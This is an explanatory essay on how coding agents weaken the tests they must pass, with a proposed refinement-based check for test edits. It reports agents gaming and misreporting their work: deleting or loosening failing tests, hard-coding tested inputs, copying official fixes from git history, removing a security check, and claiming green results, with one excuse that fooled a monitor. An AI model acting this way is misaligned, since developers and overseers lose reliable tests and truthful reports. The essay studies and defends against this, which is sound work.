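# Detecting when a coding agent's edits weaken the specification it must meet

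## Tests, specifications and the agent that can edit both

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it judges a task done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent. A program around the model sends it the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model sends a final message, but the main output is often the files the agent has written or changed on the user's machine.

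That loop doesn't establish whether the changed code is right, so agents mostly check it as human programmers do, by running the project's tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual page for another such agent, lists what the agent might do when asked to "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit the files, and run the tests again. The agent can use the same tools to edit the tests, which are usually files in the same project, although the example most naturally describes edits to the program. A user who has chosen the setting that accepts edits without asking will see no prompt when the agent edits a test.

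An agent can get a passing test run by changing the program or by changing the tests. Sometimes the task requires changing the tests, but a test edit can also lower the requirements the program must meet, and the two kinds of edit can look much the same to an observer.

### Unit tests, assertions, fixtures and mocks

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Engineers at Google use the term for tests of fairly narrow scope, such as a single class or method, and aim for about 80% of their tests to be unit tests. A test suite is a collection of tests that programmers run together, and they call it green when every test passes.

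An assertion is the line in a test that decides whether a result is acceptable. For example, an assertion in the manual for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing library, checks that converting "foo" to capitals gives "FOO". Assertions vary widely in strictness. One may check for an exact value, another only that some condition holds, and a third that bad input causes a particular error. Checking for an exact value is the strictest of these, and replacing it with a looser condition takes a few keystrokes.

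Many tests need something in place before they can run. A fixture is that preparation: prepared test data, a temporary database, a folder of sample files. A mock is a stand-in for a real component. Trenk and Bly, in *Test Doubles*, compare such stand-ins to a stunt double in a film, and their example is a shop that takes credit cards. No one wants to charge a real card every time the tests run, so the test supplies a fake card service that always answers that the payment went through. (Trenk and Bly keep the word "mock" for a stand-in whose behaviour the test itself spells out. Common usage is looser.)

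Fixtures and mocks, like assertions, help determine what a test checks. If a mock card service always approves, no test that uses it can check how the code handles a declined card, whatever the test asserts. An agent can therefore make a test easier to pass without changing its assertions. Agents also seem more likely to add mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of the test changes submitted by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those from non-agents.

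### How a test suite becomes the specification

A specification defines which outputs a program may give for which inputs. Few programs have a full one. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) describes mainstream engineering as prose specifications "(or none at all)" followed by testing and debugging. Prose can't be run, so nothing fails automatically when a program violates a sentence such as "heavier parcels cost more". Someone has to pick a few inputs, work out the right answers and write them down as assertions. Those assertions are then the part of the intention that a machine can check, and often the only part anyone has written down precisely.

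Programmers rely on tests to specify what a program must do. Google's engineers describe tests that call a program the way its users do as "explicit contracts", because a change that breaks such a test would probably break some user's work too. Programmers rely on tests even more when agents write the code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue that agents on long tasks produce too much code for people to read through, so supervision "collapses onto a single surface", the tests. Passing the tests is then both the agent's goal and the developer's sign that the program does what it should.

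A test suite is an incomplete specification. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, treat a suite as a finite set of pairs, each made of an input and an oracle (a rule that judges the output), and point out that far more programs pass the suite than meet the specification behind it. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) gives an example from the Java library commons-lang, in which a function should return the same shared empty array each time. The developers' single test runs every line of the function but checks only that the array is empty. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited program fixes that passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and rejected 26.8% of them.

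A test can also be wrong. In a case from *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a test typed into a web page before the page was ready to receive input, so the text vanished. No real user types that fast, but the agent worked around the page's own event handling until the test passed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes tests and other checks as proxies for what people want, "never the intent itself". Because a test suite is incomplete and occasionally wrong, people must be free to correct it, even though they also use it to judge the agent.

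### A function that prices parcels

A toy example will do for most of what follows. A delivery firm has a function, price(w), which takes a weight class of 0, 1 or 2 and returns a price level from 0 to 3. Its test suite contains two assertions:

- price(1) = 2
- price(2) = 3

The code wrongly returns 2 for class 2, so the second assertion fails, and someone asks a coding agent to make the test suite pass.

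The agent can repair the code so that class 2 gives 3, or it can leave the code alone and change the second assertion to price(2) ≠ 0. In either case, it can truthfully report that all tests pass. The new assertion looks reasonable, since a heavy parcel shouldn't travel at the lowest price level, and a reviewer with forty other files to read might approve it.

With three weight classes and four price levels, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible pricing functions. The original suite accepts four of them, since it fixes the prices of classes 1 and 2 and leaves class 0 open. The edited suite accepts twelve, and the faulty function is one of the eight that the original rejects.

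### Exploiting a test, weakening it, updating it

Suppose instead that the agent leaves both assertions unchanged and rewrites the function to return 2 for class 1 and 3 for everything else. The tests pass, but the firm now charges its top price for its lightest parcels. Here the agent exploits a gap in an unchanged test suite, which has no test for class 0. Zhao and colleagues encountered an extreme version of this, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. The usual defence is to add more tests, preferably some that the agent cannot see. Comparing the old and new test files doesn't help, because they are identical.

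Changing the assertion to price(2) ≠ 0 is different because it weakens the specification, which then accepts everything it accepted before and some behaviour it used to reject. *The Verification Horizon* likewise lists tampering with the tests separately from overfitting to the visible ones among the ways an agent can get a pass it does not deserve. Code that exploits a gap leaves the suite as strong as it was, but a weakened suite stays weak for whoever works on the project next. Even if the agent had also repaired the code, a later change could bring the old fault back without failing any test.

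Now suppose the firm has decided to charge classes 1 and 2 the same price. The code was right and the test was out of date. The assertion should be changed to price(2) = 2, and an agent that changes it has done its job. This edit follows an authorised change, meaning a change in required behaviour made by someone entitled to set the requirement. Such changes are common in real projects. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions one from the algebra library sympy, where an agent rightly rewrote a test to expect a value instead of an error, because the correct fix removed the error.

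It is hard to tell a weakened test from an authorised update, and the text of the edit may not be enough. Suppose the agent again changes the test to expect price(2) = 2, but this time the firm has made no decision and the agent has copied the number from the faulty code's output. The edit is character for character the same as one that records a decision, yet here it hides a fault. The difference is whether the firm made that decision, which happens outside the files. The agent may also be acting in good faith. Kim and colleagues, who wrote a rubric for judging whether agents had cheated on a benchmark, allow for an agent that makes an honest but mistaken fix and then sets an equally strict expected value to match it.

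Forbidding agents to edit tests may well be the best way to prevent this problem in a narrow task on a stable program. The manual for Python's testing library already recommends keeping tests in a separate file, partly to reduce the temptation to fit them to the code "without a good reason". As a general policy, though, a ban would stop a lot of ordinary work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 37% of the speed improvements in a collection of 1,259 by agents changed at least one test file, and most of those files already existed.

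There can be good reasons to edit a test even when the requirements haven't changed. Google's engineers hold that an ideal test changes only when the requirements do, but much of their chapter is about tests that fall short of this ideal. They call a test brittle when it fails after a harmless change to the program, typically because it checks an internal detail that users don't see. Such a test needs repair although the required behaviour is the same. A test can also go stale without failing. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this kind of upkeep, describes an agent that found affected tests only by watching for failures and so couldn't detect the stale ones. To do all of this maintenance, an agent must be able to edit both failing and passing tests.

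### The proposal: accept an edit that refines

If agents are going to edit tests, someone needs a rule for which edits to accept. Under the rubric from Kim and colleagues, an edit is legitimate if the correct fix makes the new assertion true. This works on a benchmark because the correct fix is already on file. A firm that asks an agent to repair its pricing function doesn't have the correct fix yet, so it has nothing to check the new assertion against.

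One proposed criterion is to accept an edit to a test or other specification if the new specification refines the old one, meaning that it keeps every requirement of the old one and may add more. The check compares the specifications from before and after the edit, so it doesn't require guessing the agent's motives or knowing what the finished program should look like.

The theory usually deals with contracts, which are specifications written as a precondition and a postcondition, sometimes with a list of what the code may modify. The precondition is what must hold before a call for the contract to apply, and the postcondition is what must then hold when the call ends. For the parcel function, the precondition would be that w is 0, 1 or 2, and the postcondition that the result lies between 0 and 3, equals 2 when w is 1, and equals 3 when w is 2. The call price(7) falls outside the precondition,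 so the contract guarantees nothing about it. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod count executable preconditions and postconditions among the specifications a computer can use to judge an observed result, and suggest writing them in the same language as the program.

The proposal handles the simple cases correctly. If the agent repairs the code and leaves the tests alone, the specification is unchanged and the rule allows the edit. If the agent adds an assertion that price(0) = 1, the suite keeps its existing requirements and gains one, so the rule allows that edit too. If the agent changes the second assertion to price(2) ≠ 0, the suite no longer requires class 2 to cost 3, and the rule blocks the edit. Kim and colleagues use nearly the same idea when they list a test that now accepts "a strictly larger set of outputs" among the clearest signs of weakening.

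The rule causes a problem when the firm decides to charge both classes the same. With its second assertion changed to price(2) = 2, the suite accepts four of the 64 possible functions, as many as the original suite did, but a different four. The old and new specifications are incomparable, since each accepts something the other rejects. The new one no longer guarantees the price of 3, so the rule rejects the edit even though the firm wants it, just as it would reject the same edit from an agent covering up a fault. To accept the first and reject the second, a checker needs evidence from outside the tests that the price really changed.

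## How agents weaken tests, and how often

The parcel example is made up, but an automated system for repairing tests has made nearly the same edit. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) studied a chain of agents that tests the user interface of a large business application. The system decides what to test, writes and runs the tests, and repeatedly rewrites and reruns any that fail. One test used `toBe(5)` to require that a value equal 5. In the fourth round of repairs, the system changed this to `toBeTruthy()`, which accepts practically any number except zero. Since 5 still passes, this is weakening in the strict sense.

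One navigation test kept failing, and at the seventh retry the same system deleted it from the suite. The final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. Deleting a test also weakens the suite, because the shorter suite accepts every program that passed the longer one, plus any program that failed only the deleted test.

### Weakened tests in ordinary use

Lee examined 300 consecutive reports that the system produced over 126 days and sorted them into ten families of related scenarios. Seven families ended with all their remaining tests passing. Two of the seven did so through the loosened assertion and the deleted test, so the success rate is 70% if those two count and 50% if they don't. These are small numbers from a single system, and Lee did all the classification alone. Reports with no runnable test were a more common problem than weakening, accounting for 113 of the 300.

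The case is still useful because the cause is fairly clear. The repair step's only feedback was whether the test passed on the next run. The system didn't record what each test was for, so a loosened test counted as a success just as a repaired one did. Even 5 may not have been the right value to begin with, since the system writes tests as well as repairing them. Lee's remedy is to have a person approve any change to an assertion's meaning and any drop in the number of tests.

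That system's only job was to edit tests. Most coding agents edit tests in the course of other work, and for them the closest thing to a rate of test weakening comes from Transluce, an organisation that studies how AI systems behave. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of agents. A language model used a rubric to check each transcript for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and for evasion of monitoring, where the agent weakens some form of review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

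Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe evasion in 1.9%, compared with 0.1% and 0.0% of Transluce's own sessions. The difference suggests that the rates depend heavily on who uses the agents and what they use them for.

Neither figure measures how often agents weaken tests, so "about 2%" is not that rate. In one of Zhang's examples, a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that several parts of a program work together. The agent couldn't get one of them to pass, so it deleted that test. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user that the integration tests had been converted, with a green tick. The session counts as overselling because of the summary. If the agent had deleted the test and said so, it would have weakened the suite just as much without overselling. An agent can also oversell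 its work without touching a test. Some of the evasion cases involved agents quietly disabling tests, but that category also covers agents that merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed a reviewer's approval.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Lee and Transluce had to recognise bad behaviour in records of ordinary work, where a test edit may be reasonable. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that problem by creating tasks that an agent can't pass without breaking its instructions. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real Python projects, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written task.

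A language model altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changes a single test to expect the wrong answer. For the parcel function, the task would specify a price of 3 for class 2, but the test would require 2. In the "conflicting" version, it keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory copy, so the suite requires both price(2) = 3 and price(2) = 2. None of the 64 possible pricing functions can satisfy both. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that still passed with the official fix or with no fix.

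The agents could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten attempts at each task. They had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found an incorrect test, so any pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the experiment, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. These figures describe models from 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment remains the most careful study of how agents get past a test they can't honestly satisfy.

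Many models cheated by editing the test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, test edits made up more than 79% of the cheating by Anthropic's Claude models and by Qwen3-Coder, an open model. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests, they wrote code that recognised the tested inputs, code that gave different answers to the same input at different times, and code that returned results designed to count as equal to whatever the test expected. GPT-5 and o3 each used all four methods, and each method made up at least 14% of their cheating. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tested inputs.

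In most of the runs counted in GPT-5's 76%, the agent left the test files unchanged, so the figure mostly doesn't measure weakened tests. A tool that compared the test files before and after would have found no difference in those runs.

Some of the test edits didn't weaken the tests either. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the altered test required two references to be different objects when Python always makes them the same object. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug, worked out that the test was wrong, reversed the assertion and admitted this in its summary. The run counts as cheating because the agent disobeyed two clear instructions. But neither assertion implies the other, so the edit didn't weaken the test, and the agent's version was correct. A programmer free to edit the tests should have made the same change.

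### Prompts, hidden tests and read-only tests

How often agents cheated depended heavily on the prompt. *ImpossibleBench* compared four prompts, all of which forbade changes to the tests, on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if one contradicted the specification. From the loosest prompt to the strictest, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%.

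A strict prompt does not solve the problem. It reduced cheating much less on SWE-bench, where an agent has to work across many files. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of attempts there under the strict prompt and 66% under a looser one, while Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% and 55%.

The researchers also varied the agents' access to the tests. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. With read-only tests, the agents' performance on those tasks recovered because they could consult the tests, but any edits they made had no effect on the score. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing special cases for the tests or cheating in other ways within the program itself.

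This is good evidence for giving agents read-only access to tests during narrow repairs, though *ImpossibleBench* doesn't include tasks that require the agent to update the tests.

Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop also reduced cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. At least in OpenAI's models, much of the apparent determination to cheat seems to have come from a set-up that required the agent to keep submitting answers.

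Catching the cheating afterwards was harder. When the researchers asked two Claude models to flag cheating in the transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent first wrote the correct behaviour, then reversed it to pass the altered test and described the result as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted that explanation. Transluce's figures also come from a language model reading transcripts. That model is newer and had a detailed rubric, but Transluce tuned the rubric mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the true rates could well be higher.

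### Newer models

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a more recent cheating rate of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench. The paper is about a tool that tries to prove, before an agent starts, that a task's tests contradict its description. It gives the 81% only as a headline number and doesn't say which prompt or test access produced it. Those settings changed GPT-5's rate so much that the step from 76% to 81% is not good evidence of a trend. The number does suggest that the behaviour persisted in GPT-5.6 Sol.

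Biyani and Dvijotham also describe a case where an agent changed the program to fit a bad test. The task was to change some login code and keep an existing security measure. The altered test could pass only without that measure, so the agent removed the measure, a more harmful way to cheat than editing the test, and reported that all tests passed.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), an audit from the data company Scale AI, found a steep drop in illegitimate passes among the newest models. The audit used language-model judges to review 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. It counted a violation only where the transcript showed that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate method that affected its grade. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, violations occurred in 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed. The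 rate rose to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the drop occurs because the audit covers only passes, and a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it. This explains little of the drop, however, since Fable 5 still had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

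The bigger difficulty is that most of these violations didn't involve tests. The agents had found the official solution in the project's git history, the record of its past versions, and copied it. Across all five benchmarks, violations of this kind fell from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models and from 84 to 1 between the two OpenAI models. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because they hadn't ensured that each model had the same access to the history and the internet. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, the count for the Fable models barely changed, from one violation to two.

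Test manipulation is only one of the audit's 14 kinds of violation, and the edit must have affected the grade, so weakening a test the grader never ran wouldn't count. In a case from the security scanner vuls, an agent rewrote some expected results after the user had said that the tests needed no changes. The judges didn't count this either, and labelled it a breach of the user's stated preference. In another case, an agent acknowledged that its change had broken a test, then ran the suite in a shorter mode that skipped that test and reported that the tests had passed. The judges counted this as a violation, although the agent may not have edited the test files. The audit's results for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are good, but they provide very little evidence about whether these models weaken tests less than their predecessors did.

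### What ends up in merged code

The largest comparison of coding agents with human programmers doesn't show that agents are steadily weakening the tests of the projects that use them. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) analysed 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge into the main code. All of these were merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Branch names, labels or author details showed that a coding agent had taken part in 18,375 of them.

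Projects differ a lot in how they treat tests, so the researchers compared agent and human pull requests within the same project, adjusting for the size of the change. Pull requests with agent involvement were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete existing ones. Out of every 100, about 5 to 8 fewer modified a test and about 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. When they modified a test, they added at least one assertion 23.5% of the time, compared with 19.6% for human pull requests. Both groups removed or rewrote assertions equally often, about 14% of the time.

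Milanese and colleagues also looked for the crudest kind of weakening, in which a test had its own checks before the pull request and none afterwards. This happened to 458 (0.79%) of the tests modified with agent involvement and 1,658 (0.49%) of those modified by humans alone. The agents' raw rate is higher, but the cases cluster in a few projects. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that agents do this far less often than humans in a typical project, but clearly more often in seven projects. Some of these edits may also have moved the checks to a shared helper function, which is harmless. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do, which seems right.

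Leaving old tests unchanged can also cause problems. If agents add new tests but rarely revise existing ones, outdated tests may accumulate for someone else to deal with.

### Why both pictures can be true

An agent can't pass an impossible task honestly, but most ordinary tasks have an honest solution that a capable agent can find. An agent may therefore cheat often on impossible tasks and still cheat rarely overall. Suppose that one ordinary task in a hundred contains a real contradiction between the tests and the request, and that an agent cheats on half of those. It would cheat on 50% of a benchmark made up entirely of contradictions, but contradictions would lead it to cheat on only one ordinary task in 200. These contradictions can arise by accident, such as when a firm changes its prices and forgets to update the tests, but nobody has good figures for how often agents face them in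 real work.

Merged code also excludes weakened tests that someone caught before the merge, whether a maintainer rejected the pull request or a programmer restored the test. It's hard to say how many were caught. Many of the agent-supported changes probably got little scrutiny, since half of those pull requests were merged within about 36 minutes, compared with nearly ten hours for human ones, and most of the projects were small.

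The remaining reason is that Milanese and colleagues count a rewritten assertion as one assertion removed and one added. Weakening toBe(5) to toBeTruthy() therefore counts as adding an assertion, and so does weakening price(2) = 3 to price(2) ≠ 0. The researchers state that their counts don't measure whether a test became stronger or weaker.

I wouldn't dismiss the extra assertions altogether.

Agents removed or rewrote old assertions no more often than humans did, so the surplus probably consists largely of new checks. But a new check can be redundant. If a test already requires price(2) = 3, adding price(2) > 0 increases the number of assertions without ruling out anything more. Rewriting a single assertion can remove most of what a test checks without changing that number. To see how an edit changed a test's strictness, one has to compare what the old and new versions accept, for instance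 by running both against mutants (copies of the program with small deliberate changes).

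## Refinement: when one specification is stronger than another

Refinement theory gives an exact way to compare what the old and new versions of a test accept. Computer scientists developed it to turn specifications into programs through steps they could prove correct, but its definition of refinement also applies to two versions of a specification.

### The allowed set of the pricing function

A specification can be treated as a relation, which is a set of pairs. Each pair joins an input to an output that the specification permits. The parcel function has three weight classes and four price levels, so there are twelve possible pairs. The original specification permits six of them, which form its allowed set: class 0 with any of the four prices, class 1 with price 2, and class 2 with price 3.

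A new specification refines the old one if its allowed set T lies inside the old allowed set S, that is, if T ⊆ S. A stronger specification therefore has a smaller allowed set. The new specification permits nothing that the old one forbade, so anyone who relied on the old one can rely on the new one.

For now, we assume that the function always returns a price and that every specification covers all three classes. The table compares five edits with the original.

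| Specification | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | |
| Class 2 may cost anything but 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | weaker |
| Class 0 must cost 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | stronger |
| Class 2 must cost 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | incomparable |
| Class 2 must cost more than 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | equivalent |
| Class 0 must cost 0, and class 2 anything but 0 | 0 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | incomparable |

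Replacing {3} with {1, 2, 3} adds two pairs and removes none, so it is a weakening. Restricting class 0 to {0} removes three pairs and adds none, so it is a refinement. Replacing {3} with {2} removes one pair and adds another, so neither allowed set contains the other.

### Four verdicts

A checker can distinguish all four cases by testing whether each specification's allowed set contains the other's. If both do, the specifications are equivalent. If only the old set contains the new one, the new specification is stronger. If only the new set contains the old one, the new specification is weaker. If neither set contains the other, the specifications are incomparable.

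The size of the allowed set is not enough to determine which specification is stronger. The last edit in the table permits only five pairs, one fewer than the original, yet it lets class 2 cost 1 or 2, which the original forbade. An edit that loosens one assertion and tightens an unrelated one is therefore marked "incomparable", and a rule that blocked only edits marked "weaker" would allow it. It helps if the checker also reports the pairs that the edit added, here class 2 with price 1 and class 2 with price 2, because they show a reviewer exactly where the requirement became looser.

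Inclusion is a partial order, which means that every set lies inside itself, two sets that lie inside each other are the same set, and if A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then A lies inside C. The order is "partial" because some sets are incomparable. Two written specifications can refine each other and still be different text, as price(2) = 3 and price(2) > 2 are. Refinement is therefore a partial order only if equivalent specifications count as one. Otherwise it is a preorder, a relation that has the first and third properties.

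### From correct programs to comparable specifications

The reasoning behind refinement is older than its formal definition. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P holds before program Q runs, R will hold when Q finishes. His "rules of consequence" let a programmer reuse such a result. A program that guarantees R also guarantees anything R implies, and a program that works whenever P holds also works under any condition that implies P. For example, a proof that the pricing function returns 3 for class 2 also proves that it doesn't return 0 for that class.

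Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, allowed for programs with more than one acceptable result. One of his examples finds the position of the largest value in a list and may return any such position if there is a tie. The original pricing specification likewise allows more than one result for class 0, and one way to refine it is to require a specific price.

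Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth had already proposed stepwise refinement, a method in which a programmer writes an outline and gradually replaces its vague parts with code. In his doctoral thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978), Ralph-Johan Back asked what makes such a replacement correct. In *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* (1980), he defined one program as a refinement of another if it satisfies every specification that the other satisfies. He considered requiring both programs to behave identically, but rejected this as too restrictive.

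Back illustrates the method with a program that raises one number to the power of another. Its outline contains a loop whose body must decrease a variable v while keeping a certain equation true. A program that subtracts 1 from v on each pass fills in this outline correctly, and so does a faster one that halves v whenever it is even.

Back also worked out when a specification can count as an abstract program, so that meeting a specification becomes a special case of refining it. In *The Weakest Prespecification*, Hoare and He (1985) represent both programs and specifications as relations, so meeting and refining both become inclusion of one relation in another. A program included in a specification meets it, a program included in another program is at least as deterministic (it leaves no more choices open), and a specification included in another is at least as strong. The last case applies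 to an edited test.

Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) added specifications to Dijkstra's programming language in *On the Refinement Calculus*. A "specification statement", written [pre, post], marks a place where code is still missing, and the programmer refines it until only executable code remains. In their theory, refining one part of a program also refines the whole. In the parcel example, a billing program that contains a specification of the pricing function keeps its own guarantees when someone refines that specification.

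Hoare and He later developed their approach into a book, *Unifying Theories of Programming* (1998). *Angelic Processes* (2015) explains that the book defines refinement as logical implication, so Q refines P if Q implies P for every value of the variables. For example, price(2) = 3 refines price(2) ≠ 0 because the first implies the second whatever the price is. The weakest specification is "true", which permits everything, like a test suite with no tests, and the strongest is "false", which permits nothing.

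### Checking a series of edits

A coding agent may edit the same test many times in one session. Because refinement is transitive, a checker can compare each version with the one before it. If every step is a refinement, the final version refines the original. Back used the same property to justify developing a program in many steps. If the first program satisfies the specification and each later program refines the one before it, the last program also satisfies the specification.

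A hundred small refinements therefore can't add up to a weakening. A vaguer standard, such as "nearly as strict as before", would allow one, since each edit could lose a little strictness and the losses would accumulate.

This only works if every step passes. Suppose the agent loosens the requirement for class 2 from {3} to {2, 3} and then narrows it to {2}. The second edit is a refinement, but the two together change the required price from 3 to 2. If a checker missed the first edit, or a reviewer approved it as temporary, the second would look like an improvement.

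The final specification can be acceptable even when a step fails. An agent might loosen {3} to {2, 3} while looking for a bug and restore {3} afterwards, which leaves the specification as it was. It might also change {3} to {2} and back. Those two specifications are incomparable, so both steps fail, but the final specification is equivalent to the original. When any step fails, it makes sense to compare the final version directly with the original.

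### Programs that never return

So far every call has returned a price, but a real call can run forever or crash. A claim in Hoare's notation covers only runs that terminate. Hoare counted both infinite loops and stopping at a storage or time limit as failures to terminate. Correctness in this sense is called partial correctness. A pricing function that loops forever on every class is partially correct under any specification, because it never returns a wrong price.

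Total correctness also requires the program to terminate. Dijkstra included this requirement in his "weakest precondition", the broadest condition on the starting state that guarantees the program will finish with an acceptable result.

To include termination in the allowed set, one can add "no result" as a fifth possible outcome for each class. *Specifications, Programs, and Total Correctness* (Hehner, 1999) describes a version that uses a yes-or-no variable to record whether the program halts. A total-correctness specification forbids "no result" for every input it covers, while a partial-correctness one permits it everywhere. Changing the pricing contract from total to partial correctness adds three pairs to the allowed set, one for each class, which weakens the contract even though the permitted prices stay the same.

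Choosing between total and partial correctness can reverse the direction of refinement. Suppose one pricing function handles all three classes, and another returns the same prices for classes 0 and 1 but hangs on class 2. The first function refines the second under total correctness, while the second refines the first under partial correctness. Back proved that for deterministic programs, total refinement can only add inputs on which the program terminates, partial refinement can only remove them, and each relation is the inverse of the other.

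For checking an agent's edits, total correctness is a better choice than partial correctness. Ordinary tests come close to checking it, since a test can't pass if the call it makes never returns. Contracts need more care, because a tool that proves only partial correctness will accept a function that hangs.

Hehner, however, considers total correctness a mistake. He would keep partial correctness and add a variable for time, so that a specification can limit how long a program takes. A time limit is more informative than a guarantee that the program will eventually finish, and Hehner argues that it is also easier to prove. His approach suits testing because a test can show that a call hasn't returned within a second, but not that it will never return. If a specification includes time, raising a test's limit from one second to ten weakens the specification, because the allowed set then includes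 slower runs.

### Which inputs the specification covers

If an input is missing from a set of pairs, the pairs alone don't show why. The precondition may exclude the input, in which case the contract guarantees nothing about it, or the contract may cover the input but permit no output.

In *Theory of Programs*, Meyer (2015) defines a specification as a relation (the postcondition) together with a set of inputs (the precondition). A new specification refines the old one if it covers at least the same inputs and, for those inputs, permits only outputs that the old one permitted. Meyer also lets the new version have additional states, for example if the firm introduced a weight class 3.

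Suppose an agent narrows the pricing contract's precondition to classes 0 and 1. The pairs for those classes all belong to the old allowed set, so a checker that compared only the listed pairs would report a refinement. But the contract no longer restricts the output for class 2, so the faulty function that charges 2 for it now meets the contract. The edit is not a refinement under Meyer's definition because the new contract covers fewer inputs.

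A checker that compares only the listed input-output pairs can also reject a good edit. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhacements* (2016) has an example with the numbers 0 to 3 as both inputs and outputs. The old specification covers inputs 1 and 2. It permits outputs 0, 1 and 2 for input 1, and outputs 1, 2 and 3 for input 2. The new specification covers all four inputs and permits only outputs 1 and 2 for inputs 1 and 2. Neither list of pairs contains the other, since the new one drops some of the old pairs and adds pairs for inputs 0 and 3. The new specification is still a refinement, because it only narrows the outputs permitted for inputs 1 and 2, and the old one set no requirements for inputs 0 and 3.

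Plain inclusion gives the right answer if the allowed set for every input outside the precondition contains every outcome, including "no result". Lecture notes from the University of Washington contain much the same idea in logic, with a contract turned into the formula "if the precondition holds, then the postcondition holds". The formula is automatically true when the precondition is false, so any behaviour satisfies it in that case.

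Class 0 shows why "no result" has to be among the outcomes. The original contract permits all four prices for class 0, but it requires the function to return one. If an agent removes class 0 from the precondition, the permitted prices don't change. The only new pair is class 0 with "no result", so a checker that ignored termination would report the two contracts as equivalent.

The literature also uses "refinement" for a second relation. Meyer and Weber (2025) call it "specialization" in *Meanings as programs*, a revised version of Meyer's theory with proofs checked in Isabelle/HOL. Both relations require the outputs to be at least as restricted as before, but specialization allows the new version to cover fewer inputs.

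A contract that covers no inputs is the weakest possible contract under refinement but the strongest under specialization. A checker that used specialization by mistake would therefore approve each edit as an agent narrowed the precondition until no input satisfied it.

### Specifications that nothing can satisfy

Suppose someone keeps the assertion price(2) = 3 and adds price(2) = 2, as in the conflicting tasks of *ImpossibleBench*. No price for class 2 now satisfies both assertions, so the allowed set shrinks from six pairs to five. All five were in the original set, so the refinement check reports that the new specification is stronger.

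The verdict is correct by the definition, because a specification that permits no price for class 2 can't permit one that the old specification forbade. But the verdict is useless to a firm that wants to price its parcels.

The strongest specification is what Morgan and colleagues call a "miracle", written [true, false]. It must work from any starting state and finish in a state where "false" holds. No executable program can do this, yet the miracle refines every specification. Dijkstra had excluded miracles with his Law of the Excluded Miracle, which states that no program can be guaranteed to finish in an impossible state. Morgan and colleagues allow them again because they simplify the derivation of programs, much as negative numbers simplify arithmetic.

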